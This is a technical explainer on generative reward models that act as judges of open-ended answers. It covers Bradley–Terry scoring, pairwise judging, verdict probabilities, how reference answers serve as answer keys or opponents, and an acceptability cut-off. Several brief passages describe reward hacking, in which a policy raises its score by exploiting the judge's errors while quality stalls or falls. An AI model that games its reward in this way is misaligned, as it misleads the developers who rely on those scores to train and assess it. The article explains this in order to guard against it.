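# Generative reward models as judges of open-ended answers, and the role of reference answers

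## Open-ended tasks, reward models and reference answers

A generative reward model is a language model that judges another language model's output and writes its judgement as text. Developers use these judges to train chatbots and writing assistants on open-ended tasks, such as stories, summaries, advice and role-play, which have many acceptable answers. Developers often give the judge a reference answer, which is a response that someone has supplied as a good one. How much the reference helps depends on the task, because two good answers to the same request may have almost nothing in common.

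Writers could answer the prompt "Write a two-sentence story about a lost key" in different ways. One might write, "Grandmother lost the key to the piano the week my grandfather died. We found it forty years later, sewn into the hem of the dress she had asked to be buried in." Another might write, "The locksmith charged me ninety pounds to open my own front door. The key was in the lock, on the inside." A writer with children in mind might offer, "A crow stole the key to the town jail and dropped it in the sheriff's soup. He swallowed it, so the robbers had to stay for breakfast."

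All three stories do what the prompt asks, but they share nothing except the key and a few small words, so a program that required an exact match with the piano story would reject the other two. Counting shared words would hardly help. Cutting the piano story off after "forty years later" would remove its point, but the shortened version would still share far more words with the original than the crow story does.

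The acceptable set for a prompt is all the responses that meet the standard for that prompt. For the story prompt, the set contains a vast number of stories but excludes a three-sentence story, a story about an umbrella and, if the standard includes quality, a dull story. For "What is 17 times 24?", the set has only one member if we ignore differences in wording. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of training for writing and role-play, draws the same contrast between mathematics and programming, where a score can often come from a checkable answer, and open-ended tasks, which need judgements on several interacting qualities that are hard to specify in full.

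People can still prefer some acceptable answers to others. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one begins with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. Many users would prefer the warmer reply, though the blunt one is also sound advice.

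### How a reward model trains a policy

A reward model scores the responses of another model, called the policy, and those scores serve as the policy's training signal. In the training loop Lambert describes, the policy writes one or more responses to a prompt from a dataset. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over thousands or millions of batches.

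Most recipes also penalise the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself, saved before this stage of training began. Researchers call that copy the "reference model", though it has nothing to do with reference answers. The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimisation, the policy will find responses that exploit the reward model's errors, raising its score while quality stalls or falls, a problem known as reward hacking.

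Much of the work on open-ended tasks uses one of two training methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each score against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses and $A_i$ is the "advantage". Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Group scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. GRPO omits the second network, typically as large as the policy, that older methods use to estimate the expected score (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

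Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy without the scoring loop. It starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the policy's probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the frozen copy as the baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training a classifier, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. A judge may still have chosen the preferred response in each pair.

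### Numbers and verdicts

The most common kind of reward model outputs a number and nothing else. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single score, and train it on pairs in which people have marked the response they prefer. To get from scores to choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of response A beating response B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

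$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a chance of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made.

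The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change them, so no one can tell from a score of 3 alone whether a response belongs to the acceptable set. The formula also gives each response a single fixed score. If people tend to prefer the piano story to the locksmith, the locksmith to the crow and the crow to the piano, no three scores can reproduce their preferences.

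A generative reward model (GenRM) writes its judgement as text, sometimes after a passage of reasoning, instead of outputting a single number. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read a prompt and two responses and produce a token (a word or fragment of a word) naming the better one. This method doesn't assume that each response has a fixed strength. The reward can be the verdict itself, or it can be derived from the probability the judge gives to the verdict token. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the logarithm of that probability as the score.

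In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge wrote that the user had asked for two species and B named three, and it chose A. The same model without that training wrote that B's list was more comprehensive and could be more helpful. Readers can compare the two written explanations, which they couldn't do with scores alone, but the stated reasons may not have produced the verdicts.

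It is less clear whether verdicts are more accurate than numbers. Mahan and colleagues started all their models from the same base, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons on general instructions. Without further training, the base model agreed with the labels 52.25% of the time when it answered at once, barely above chance, and 67.75% when it reasoned first. Training raised the generative judge's agreement to about 73–74%, level with a Bradley–Terry model. The generative judges did markedly better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and *GRAM* (2025) likewise found that generative reward models generalized better to new data than models that output numbers. Lambert, however, writes that generative models tend to score below existing reward models on the standard tests. The claims may be compatible, since a comparison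 using one small base model does not establish which kind of model scores highest on those tests.

Generative reward models have a practical advantage over standard ones, which read a prompt and one response and output a number. A generative model works from written instructions, so a developer can also give it criteria, warnings or a reference answer, and can change any of them without retraining it.

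### One response or two

Pointwise judging scores one response alone, and pairwise judging chooses between two. This distinction is separate from whether a judge produces a number or a verdict. The Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs of responses but scores each response separately. A developer can ask a generative judge either to rate a story out of ten or to pick the better of two.

Pointwise scores tend to cluster near the maximum. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to research a question and write a report, first used a judge that marked each criterion as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The score was roughly 1 in about half of all cases. The developers suspected that the judge was lenient because it had nothing to compare against. This is a serious problem for GRPO, because if every response in a group scores 1, none scores above the average and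 the policy learns nothing from the group.

Comparing two responses forces a judge to distinguish between them. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) makes the usual argument that in subjective tasks such as role-play, a reliable absolute scale is hard to define, and judging which response does the task better gives a more stable signal. The method has the judge compare every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt.

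*MatrixReward* (2026) tests this more directly, using a method that judges responses against a list of criteria written for each prompt. When the judge compared responses with each other on every criterion, the resulting policy averaged 63.02 over four benchmarks. When it scored each response independently, with the rest of the method unchanged, the average fell to 57.86. The five-point gap is sizeable, but it comes from one method and its developers' own experiments.

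Scoring eight responses pointwise takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28. Developers can save money by comparing only some pairs, but the results then depend partly on luck, since a mediocre story wins if it is paired with a worse one. Li and colleagues call this risk "pair dependence" and contrast it with the typical risk of pointwise scoring, saturation, in which scores bunch together.

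### Three uses of a reference answer

Automatic scoring of text began with reference answers. BLEU, a measure of machine translation from 2002, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with professional translations of the same passage and penalises output that is too short. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries, counting the word sequences and word pairs they shared with "ideal" summaries written by people. Translation researchers already knew that a sentence has many correct translations, but these measures could reward only the variations that appeared in the references. Number-output reward models, which learned from human choices, could score answers without a reference. In 2023 researchers began prompting general-purpose language models to act as judges. Mahan and colleagues cite an early finding that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80%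 of the time, about as often as experts agreed with one another. The first language models trained specifically as judges appeared the same year, and more followed in 2024, including those in *Generative Verifiers*, which treats reward modelling as next-token prediction. Because these judges read text, a developer can give them a reference answer and instructions on how to use it.

The oldest use of a reference answer is as an answer key, which the response has to match in content. If the question is the capital of Australia and the key is "Canberra", a judge should pass "It's Canberra, not Sydney" and fail "Sydney". A language model can accept a correct answer whose wording would fail a string match. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies such generative judges to reinforcement learning in a range of subjects beyond mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can check answers. The method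 still doesn't suit the story prompt about a lost key, because the three stories have different events and characters, and a judge that required a match with the answer key would have to fail two of them.

A reference can also serve as an example of a good answer to guide the judge as it assesses others. For instance, the judge might be given a good story about a lost key and asked which of two new ones is better. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) includes a judging prompt of this kind, with a question, a reference answer and two candidates, A and B. The criteria are relevance, clarity and concision, and the answer must also not contradict the reference. This last requirement means that the reference still serves partly as an answer key. That is reasonable for a factual question but would be odd for fiction, where a story in which nobody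 finds the key contradicts a reference story in which someone does, and may be just as good.

The reference can serve as an opponent, with the judge asked "Is this new story better than the reference story?" The response no longer has to resemble the reference, so a very different story can win. Reward models that output a number have long been used in a similar way. Mahan and colleagues describe earlier training schemes that took the score of each new response and subtracted the score of a reference completion, written either by a person or by the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference determines the probability that the new response beats the reference. *GRAM* uses "reference response" more loosely, to mean whichever of two responses is not currently being scored, so it may not be a good one.

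The wording of a judging prompt can favor one answer. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a prompt that describes response A as a model's answer "that may need improvement" and response B as "a high-quality reference answer", then asks which is better. The prompt warns the judge against position bias and length bias, but its labels already indicate which response should win, so a judge that takes them at face value may choose B without reading closely.

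The strength of the opponent also matters. After its pointwise scores inflated, *QUEST* had a stronger "teacher" model write a report for each question and asked the judge whether the trained model's report won, tied or lost against it, for a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. Early in training, the model's reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so the judge answered "lose" in nearly every case and the scores fell towards zero. *QUEST* then had to look for another way of comparing reports.

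## How a comparison with a good answer can test whether another is acceptable

A response can lose to a reference answer and still be good enough. The repeated "lose" verdicts in *QUEST* therefore didn't show whether any of the early reports met the standard for the question. A verdict alone doesn't show whether a response fell slightly or far short of the reference. A developer can estimate that gap from the probability the judge assigned to the verdict, and can then judge whether the response is acceptable if they also know how far the reference exceeds the standard.

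### What the judge reads and how it learns

Mahan and colleagues give their judge instructions, the user's conversation and two responses, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge is instructed to choose the assistant that answers the user better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignoring the responses' order and length and the assistants' names. The wording comes from MT-Bench, an earlier test of chatbots, but Mahan and colleagues removed the option of declaring a tie. One version of the judge replies with a single letter, and another writes a short explanation first. Neither version's prompt has a separate place for a reference answer, so a developer who wants to compare a response with a reference puts the reference in one of the two response slots.

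The single-letter judge learns as a classifier does. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the correct letter $I$. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The loss is largest when the judge is confident and wrong. It is 0.11 if the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the judge gives it only 0.1.

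The judge that writes explanations is harder to train, because the datasets record which response won but not why. Mahan and colleagues had the model write explanations and checked whether each ended in the correct letter. In one experiment they discarded those that didn't and trained the model to imitate the rest. In another they kept both kinds and used DPO to make the model favour the explanations that led to the correct letter. As a shortcut, they also tried showing a model the correct letter in advance and having it write a justification.

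After three rounds of training on UltraFeedback, the DPO judge and the shortcut scored almost the same on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models with other kinds of prompts, the DPO judge scored 82.6% and the shortcut 69.5%, which was lower than the model scored before this training. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications differed too much from what the model would have written on its own, so it could learn them for familiar prompts but wrote something different when the prompts changed.

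The methods differed more on reasoning problems. After training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic, the number-output models agreed with about 94% of held-out labels and the DPO judge with 90.2%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the DPO judge still scored 87.2%, while the Bradley–Terry model scored below chance. These results all date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges.

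*Generative Verifiers*, from the same year, describes a verifier that judges one solution at a time. The prompt is "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes". The tasks were mathematics and word-manipulation puzzles, where an answer is either right or wrong. When the verifier chose among many attempts by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Gains like this depend partly on having many attempts. On abstract algebra, a single attempt succeeded 37.9% of the time. The success rate rose to 50% when a standard verifier chose among 32 attempts, and to 53.5% when the generative verifier chose.

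This method used reference solutions to create the verifier's training data, but the finished verifier was not given any. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training explanations with access to a solution that had the correct final answer. Verifiers trained on these explanations did markedly better than verifiers trained on explanations written without a reference.

### From two letters to a verdict probability

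Before a language model produces a token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A judge choosing between "A" and "B" will put most of the probability on those two letters, but some will go to other tokens, such as "Both" or "Neither". To get the verdict probability, a developer drops the other tokens and rescales:

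$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{P(\text{"A"})}{P(\text{"A"}) + P(\text{"B"})} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits of the two letters. If "A" has a probability of 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the verdict probability for A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024), which studies how models and people judge whether one sentence follows from another, uses the general form of this calculation, a softmax over only the permitted options. With two options, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, with logits in place of scores. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, however, $z_A$ would change if response B changed.

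Rescaling can hide how little probability the judge gave to either "A" or "B". Probabilities of 0.03 for "A" and 0.01 for "B" also give 0.75, although 96% of the probability went to other tokens. The result also depends on the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would change 0.75 to 0.63, so a cut-off chosen at one temperature won't be equivalent at another.

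Keeping only a judge's most likely score discards useful information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. Much of the advantage came from close comparisons, where the most likely scores were often tied but the averages still differed.

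### Why reasoning pushes the probability towards 0 or 1

Suppose a judge compares the piano story with the crow story and first writes a paragraph on how much grief the piano story conveys in two sentences. That paragraph nearly determines the verdict letter, and the piano story might get a probability of 0.99. On another run, the same judge might write about the comic timing of the robbers' breakfast and give the piano story 0.01. The judge is still uncertain, but the uncertainty now shows in which paragraph it writes rather than in the probability from a single run.

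To recover the uncertainty, a developer has to sample several passages of reasoning, known as traces, and average the results:

$$p(A \succ B) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(A \mid \text{trace}_k)$$

If the piano story gets 0.99 in seven traces out of ten and 0.01 in the other three, the average is about 0.70, which is far from the figure in any single trace.

Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's answers. They placed the possible answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from RewardBench without reasoning, the average standard deviation was 0.065. When it wrote one explanation first, this fell to 0.002. The drop was proportionally smaller for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from 0.318 to 0.215.

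Leaving out the reasoning would preserve the spread, but it can make the verdict much less accurate. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, picked the better of two MT-Bench responses 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without. Wang and colleagues think a small model needs the reasoning here because comparing two texts at once is more demanding. When judges gave scores instead of naming a winner, averaging the scores worked better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

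Both 2024 projects sampled up to 32 traces. Mahan and colleagues counted the letters and took the majority, which added 1.6 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench compared with a single trace. *Generative Verifiers* averaged the probability of "Yes". In one of its examples, Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the total time went to editing. The solution being judged divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12%, but the right answer is 20%. A number-output verifier gave this solution 0.84, while the average over reasoning traces was 0.25. However, averaging can't correct a mistake that every trace repeats, and 32 traces take 32 times as much computation as one.

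### The acceptability test

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a response beats the reference depends on the difference between their scores. Let $r$ be the response's score, $r^*$ the reference's score and $c$ the standard, meaning the lowest score that is acceptable for this prompt. The response is acceptable if $r \ge c$. Subtracting $r^*$ from both sides doesn't alter the condition, and neither does applying the logistic function, which always rises as its input rises:

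$$r \ge c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r - r^* \ge c - r^* \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sigma(r - r^*) \ge \sigma(c - r^*)$$

The left side of the last inequality is the response's chance of beating the reference, which the verdict probability estimates, and the right side is the cut-off. A developer needs to know only the margin between $r^*$ and $c$, not their separate values.

Suppose the piano story is the reference, with a score of 2, and the standard is 0.5. The cut-off is then σ(0.5 − 2) = σ(−1.5), or about 0.18. If the crow story has a score of 1.2, its chance of beating the piano story is σ(−0.8), or about 0.31. This is above the cut-off, so the crow story is acceptable even though it loses 69% of the time. A dull story with a score of 0 would fail because it would win only about 12% of the time.

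A cut-off of 0.5 would reject the crow story, along with every other story that scores between 0.5 and 2. That cut-off answers a different question, which is whether the new story is at least as good as the reference. It tests acceptability only when the reference sits exactly on the standard. The better the reference, the lower the cut-off has to be:

| Margin of the reference above the standard | Cut-off |
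|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

Low cut-offs are hard to use. With a margin of 4, a response that only just meets the standard wins about twice in 100 comparisons. A judge that writes 32 traces will more often than not record no wins for it, just as it would for a hopeless response. A competent but unremarkable reference may therefore separate acceptable from unacceptable responses better than a brilliant one.

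The number of traces matters even at a cut-off of 0.18. Suppose each trace ends in a clear win or loss and the crow story's true chance of winning is 0.31. With one trace, the story fails 69% of the time. With eight traces, it needs at least two wins to pass and fails about 24% of the time. With 32 traces, it needs at least six wins and fails about 4% of the time.

Mahan and colleagues use the same relationship for a different purpose. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

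$$r - r^* = \log\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the chance of beating the reference. They propose this quantity, the log-odds, as a reward for training. The crow story's reward would be −0.8, and a story that matched the reference would earn 0. The reward is then unbounded, so the policy always gains by writing something better. The acceptability test only asks whether the log-odds reach −1.5.

### What the test assumes

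The reference must itself be acceptable, and the developer must know by what margin. If the piano story's score were really 1 instead of 2, a cut-off of 0.18 would admit stories that score as low as −0.5, one point below the standard. A developer could estimate the margin by asking people to mark a sample of responses as acceptable or not, then finding the win rate against the reference that best separates the two groups. The estimate would hold only for prompts with similar standards and references of similar quality.

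Quality also has to lie on a single scale. An exquisite story about an umbrella might often beat the piano story, but it isn't acceptable because it isn't about a lost key. A developer can check firm requirements like this separately before comparing responses. Responses with different kinds of strengths are harder to handle, because the result may depend on which reference they are compared with. The verdict must also not depend on the order of the two responses.

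The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that across comparisons where the judge gives a response a probability of 0.3, people would prefer that response about 30% of the time. The loss for the single-letter judge encourages this on data like its training data, because the judge minimises its average loss by outputting the true frequencies. Training on explanations with DPO may not produce calibrated probabilities, because it rewards the judge for reaching the right letter and not for being unsure when people disagree.

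Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, without training it as a judge, score MT-Bench responses one at a time. They turned the scores into a predicted preference for each pair and compared the predictions with the share of people who preferred each response. The mean squared error was 0.145 when they took the most likely score and 0.097 when they averaged over the possible scores. Even the lower figure means a root-mean-square error of about 0.31, which is large compared with a cut-off of 0.18. GPT-4o never compared the responses directly, so a trained pairwise judge may do better.

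A judge that is well calibrated on clean data may also be poorly calibrated in ordinary use. *Reward Auditor* argues that a reward model can pick the right response while giving it dangerously low confidence, a weakness that accuracy scores don't show. Its method measures the model's confidence in the preferred response for a set of pairs, alters the pairs, for example by adding typos or changing the format, and then measures the confidence again. A statistical test on the paired differences shows whether confidence has systematically fallen. A shift in confidence can change the result of the acceptability test even when accuracy stays the same. If a change of format lowered the crow story's chance from 0.31 to 0.15, the judge would still prefer the piano story, but the acceptability test would now reject the crow story.

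Finally, the judge has to detect the differences that matter. A judge that couldn't distinguish good stories from bad ones would give every comparison a probability of about 0.5, so every response would pass a cut-off of 0.18, including the dull ones. With a cut-off of 0.5 or higher, such a judge would reject responses erratically and a developer would probably notice, but with a low cut-off, the results would look like those of a policy that always succeeds. Developers can guard against this by including some responses they know to be unacceptable and checking that the judge puts them below the cut-off.

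### Learning the standard from rejected answers

Comparisons between responses contain no information about $c$, since people asked for the better of two stories will choose one even if both are terrible. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect the missing information by giving annotators an "outside option", which lets them reject every response. They note that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its creators used it only to remove those pairs.

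The method borrows from economists' models of how people choose among products when they can also buy nothing. Each response has a score $R$, measured from the standard, so that $R = r - c$ and the outside option has a score of 0. With $J$ responses on offer, the chance that an annotator picks response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the outside option. For the piano story $R$ is 1.5 and for the crow story it is 0.7, so an annotator offered both would choose the piano story 60% of the time, choose the crow story 27% and reject both 13%. The reward model learns scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. A response counts as acceptable if $R$ is above 0.

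Here the outside option serves as the standard. Compared with it alone, the crow story would win 67% of the time, and the right cut-off is 0.5. The developer doesn't have to find a reference answer or work out its margin. The reward model learns $R$ directly, without a separate estimate of $c$, and the theory allows the standard to vary by prompt. A factual question, for instance, might have a higher standard than a request for a story.

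However, rebalancing the training data can shift the zero point. Developers often rebalance datasets in which one outcome is rare, and annotators may rarely reject every response, but Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing in this case. Suppose annotators choose each of two responses 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time, and a developer resamples the data until each outcome makes up a third. Every score would fall by log(0.45/0.10), or about 1.5. The ranking would not change, but the crow story's score would drop from 0.7 to −0.8, making it "unacceptable".

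Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews, without human annotators. They trained a small language model to write positive reviews and had it continue the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, from −1 for negative to 1 for positive, and the outside option scored 0. They simulated each choice by adding random noise to the three scores and taking the highest, then trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

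Rho and Lee used the reward model to choose the best of several responses. With one response per prompt, it passed 104 unacceptable responses. When it chose the best of 32, average quality rose, but it passed 210 unacceptable responses. On hard prompts, where good responses are rare, a larger batch gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. They therefore raised the threshold for larger batches and let the system return nothing if no response cleared it. Wrongly accepted responses fell from 210 to 63.

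They describe the loss of quality as negligible, since the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the stricter system rejected far more acceptable responses, 548 compared with 74, so recall, the share of acceptable responses that it passed, fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. That trade-off may be acceptable for a medical chatbot that can hand the question to a person. It would be a poor way to judge fiction, because the system might reject acceptable stories that are unusual.

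The experiment shows that a reward model can recover a fixed standard, but it also leaves untested the hardest part of the idea, which is whether human annotators have one. Sentiment lies on one scale, and the simulated annotators applied the same standard of 0 to every prompt. People asked whether a story is good enough may disagree with one another, or apply a different standard after reading several bad stories in a row.

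### Reference answers in a 2025 training system

*Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), the technical report for a model from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a generative reward model that compares candidate answers with reference answers across many kinds of task. For factual questions with one correct answer, the reference is that answer. For creative writing and open-ended conversation, Tencent still supplies a carefully chosen reference, but the reward model treats it as a "semantic anchor" and doesn't require an exact match. The term suggests that the reference guides meaning more loosely than an answer key would, though it may still pull responses towards its own content.

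Tencent trained this reward model on about 200,000 pairs of varied responses sampled from several versions of Hunyuan-TurboS. Human annotators marked the better response in each pair, with agreement above 93%. The developers then added copies with the order reversed to reduce position bias. A version that reasons before judging was markedly more accurate on problems with several steps, but needed more compute to run.

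In the second stage of reinforcement learning, which covered general tasks, Tencent used different rewards for different tasks. For questions about a text, a model that checks consistency scored the answers to objective questions, and a comparative reward model scored the answers to subjective ones. Tencent also used comparative judgements for creative writing, and its report says they reduced reward hacking. The developers combined these judgements with automatic checks that the writing followed the user's instructions, because a comparison on quality might miss a story that ignored them.

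The report also addresses a weakness of GRPO. Because GRPO scores each response only relative to its group, it reinforces the best response even if all of them are bad. Suppose four stories have chances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15 of beating the reference. None reaches the cut-off of 0.18, but the last would have an advantage of about 1.6, so training would make it more likely. Tencent rescales the rewards within each group so that undesirable responses get negative advantages and desirable ones get positive advantages. This requires a way to tell which responses are undesirable in themselves, and the report doesn't explain where Tencent sets the boundary.

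The report also doesn't give a formula for turning the reward model's preference into a score, or say whether the score uses the verdict probability. It reports no experiment that removes the reference answers to measure their contribution. Such gaps are common in the documentation of large models. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the report on another model trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and other tasks, says that developers of reasoning models have often omitted the crucial details of their training methods from their technical reports.

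## The reference as answer key: scoring by match and by likelihood

*Crossing the Reward Bridge*, by Su and colleagues in another group at Tencent, gives the full method for a generative reward model with a narrower task than the one behind Hunyuan-TurboS. The model is trained to decide whether a free-form exam answer matches an expert's answer. The reference is an answer key, so a response earns no extra reward for improving on it.

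### A 7-billion-parameter exam marker

A simple program can check whether an answer is "408", but many exam answers are longer. Su and colleagues report that only 60.3% of the maths problems they examined, and 45.4% of questions from a wider range of subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

They used two sets of questions, which GPT-4o-mini translated from Chinese. The first contains 773,000 school maths problems from educational websites. Its reference answers average 34 to 54 words, depending on school level, because many include working or cover several sub-questions. The second contains 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics, psychology and chemistry. These were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference.

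Removing the options from a multiple-choice question can increase the number of acceptable answers. "Which of these is a symptom of anaemia?" has one right answer if the options are fatigue, earache, a rash and a sore knee. Without the options, "pale skin" and "shortness of breath" are also right, but the answer key still lists only "fatigue". If the dataset includes questions like this, the reward model will mark some correct responses wrong.

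The researchers trained the reward model on responses judged by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. To get these responses, they took 20,000 questions from each set and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them, with the larger model as judge. They collected four responses to each question and used the resulting 160,000 examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reward model. Because the policy was still learning, its responses included the kind of badly formatted answers that the reward model would later have to judge. The researchers left these 40,000 questions out of the main experiments.

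The finished reward model reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response. It outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, without reasoning first. The binary reward is simply this verdict. The soft reward uses the verdict probability:

$$r = \begin{cases} P(1) & \text{if the verdict is } 1 \\ 1 - P(0) & \text{if the verdict is } 0 \\ 0 & \text{for any other output} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.30 and "0" a probability of 0.65, with 0.05 left for other tokens. The soft reward is then 0.30 if the model outputs "1" and 0.35 (1 − 0.65) if it outputs "0". The binary reward for the same response would be 1 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise.

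Su and colleagues compared the two rewards under three reinforcement-learning algorithms, using 30,000 training questions from each set. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the trained policy answered correctly. Before training, the policy scored 43.4% on school maths and 15.0% on the college subjects.

| Algorithm | School maths, binary | School maths, soft | College subjects, binary | College subjects, soft |
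|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

The soft reward made no useful difference in maths. Su and colleagues think the reward model gave its maths verdicts probabilities close to 1, which would make the two rewards nearly identical. In the college subjects, the soft reward helped with two of the three algorithms. With 6,000 test questions, a gap of four points is too large to come from the choice of questions, though it might shrink if the researchers repeated the training.

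Replacing a fixed rule with a judge mattered more. When the reward depended on whether the reference text appeared in the response, the policy scored between 24.2% and 26.3% in the college subjects. As the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the score under the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the score under the reward model rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. This experiment used the binary reward, so the improvement came from using a model to judge the answers, not from soft rewards, which the paper's introduction credits with scaling better than rules. A soft version of the rule, which measured word overlap, did worse than the strict rule in every comparison.

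One weakness is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose verdicts trained the reward model, also marked the test answers, so any mistake the two models shared would have counted as progress. GPT-4o agreed closely with Qwen's marking, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.86. This makes gross errors unlikely, although GPT-4o could make some of the same mistakes.

### Rewards that need no judge

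An answer key can also produce a reward without a judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called VeriFree, in which the policy writes its reasoning and the reference answer then takes the place of the policy's own answer. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference text. If the policy has reasoned about the capital of Australia and would write "Canberra" 70% of the time, the reward is 0.7.

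The method follows from a short calculation. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the policy's answer and $y^*$ the reference. A strict marker gives 1 if $y$ is identical to $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, so the average reward for a passage of reasoning is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability. The strict marker would give the Canberra reasoning a run of ones and zeros that averaged 0.7, whereas VeriFree gives it 0.7 every time, so the training signal is less noisy. The two are equivalent only if exactly one string of text is correct. If the reference is "8/5", a sensible marker would also accept "1.6", but the probability of "1.6" adds nothing to the VeriFree reward.

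Training also makes the reference answer more likely after the reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Two earlier methods did this at full weight, however poor the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with seven apples when the right answer is six. At full weight, training would teach the policy to write "6" after reasoning that leads to seven. VeriFree largely avoids this because "6" is improbable after such reasoning, so the reward is small.

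On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, VeriFree raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3% to 46.9%. The more complex method of training with a separate verifier model raised it only slightly more, to 47.0%.

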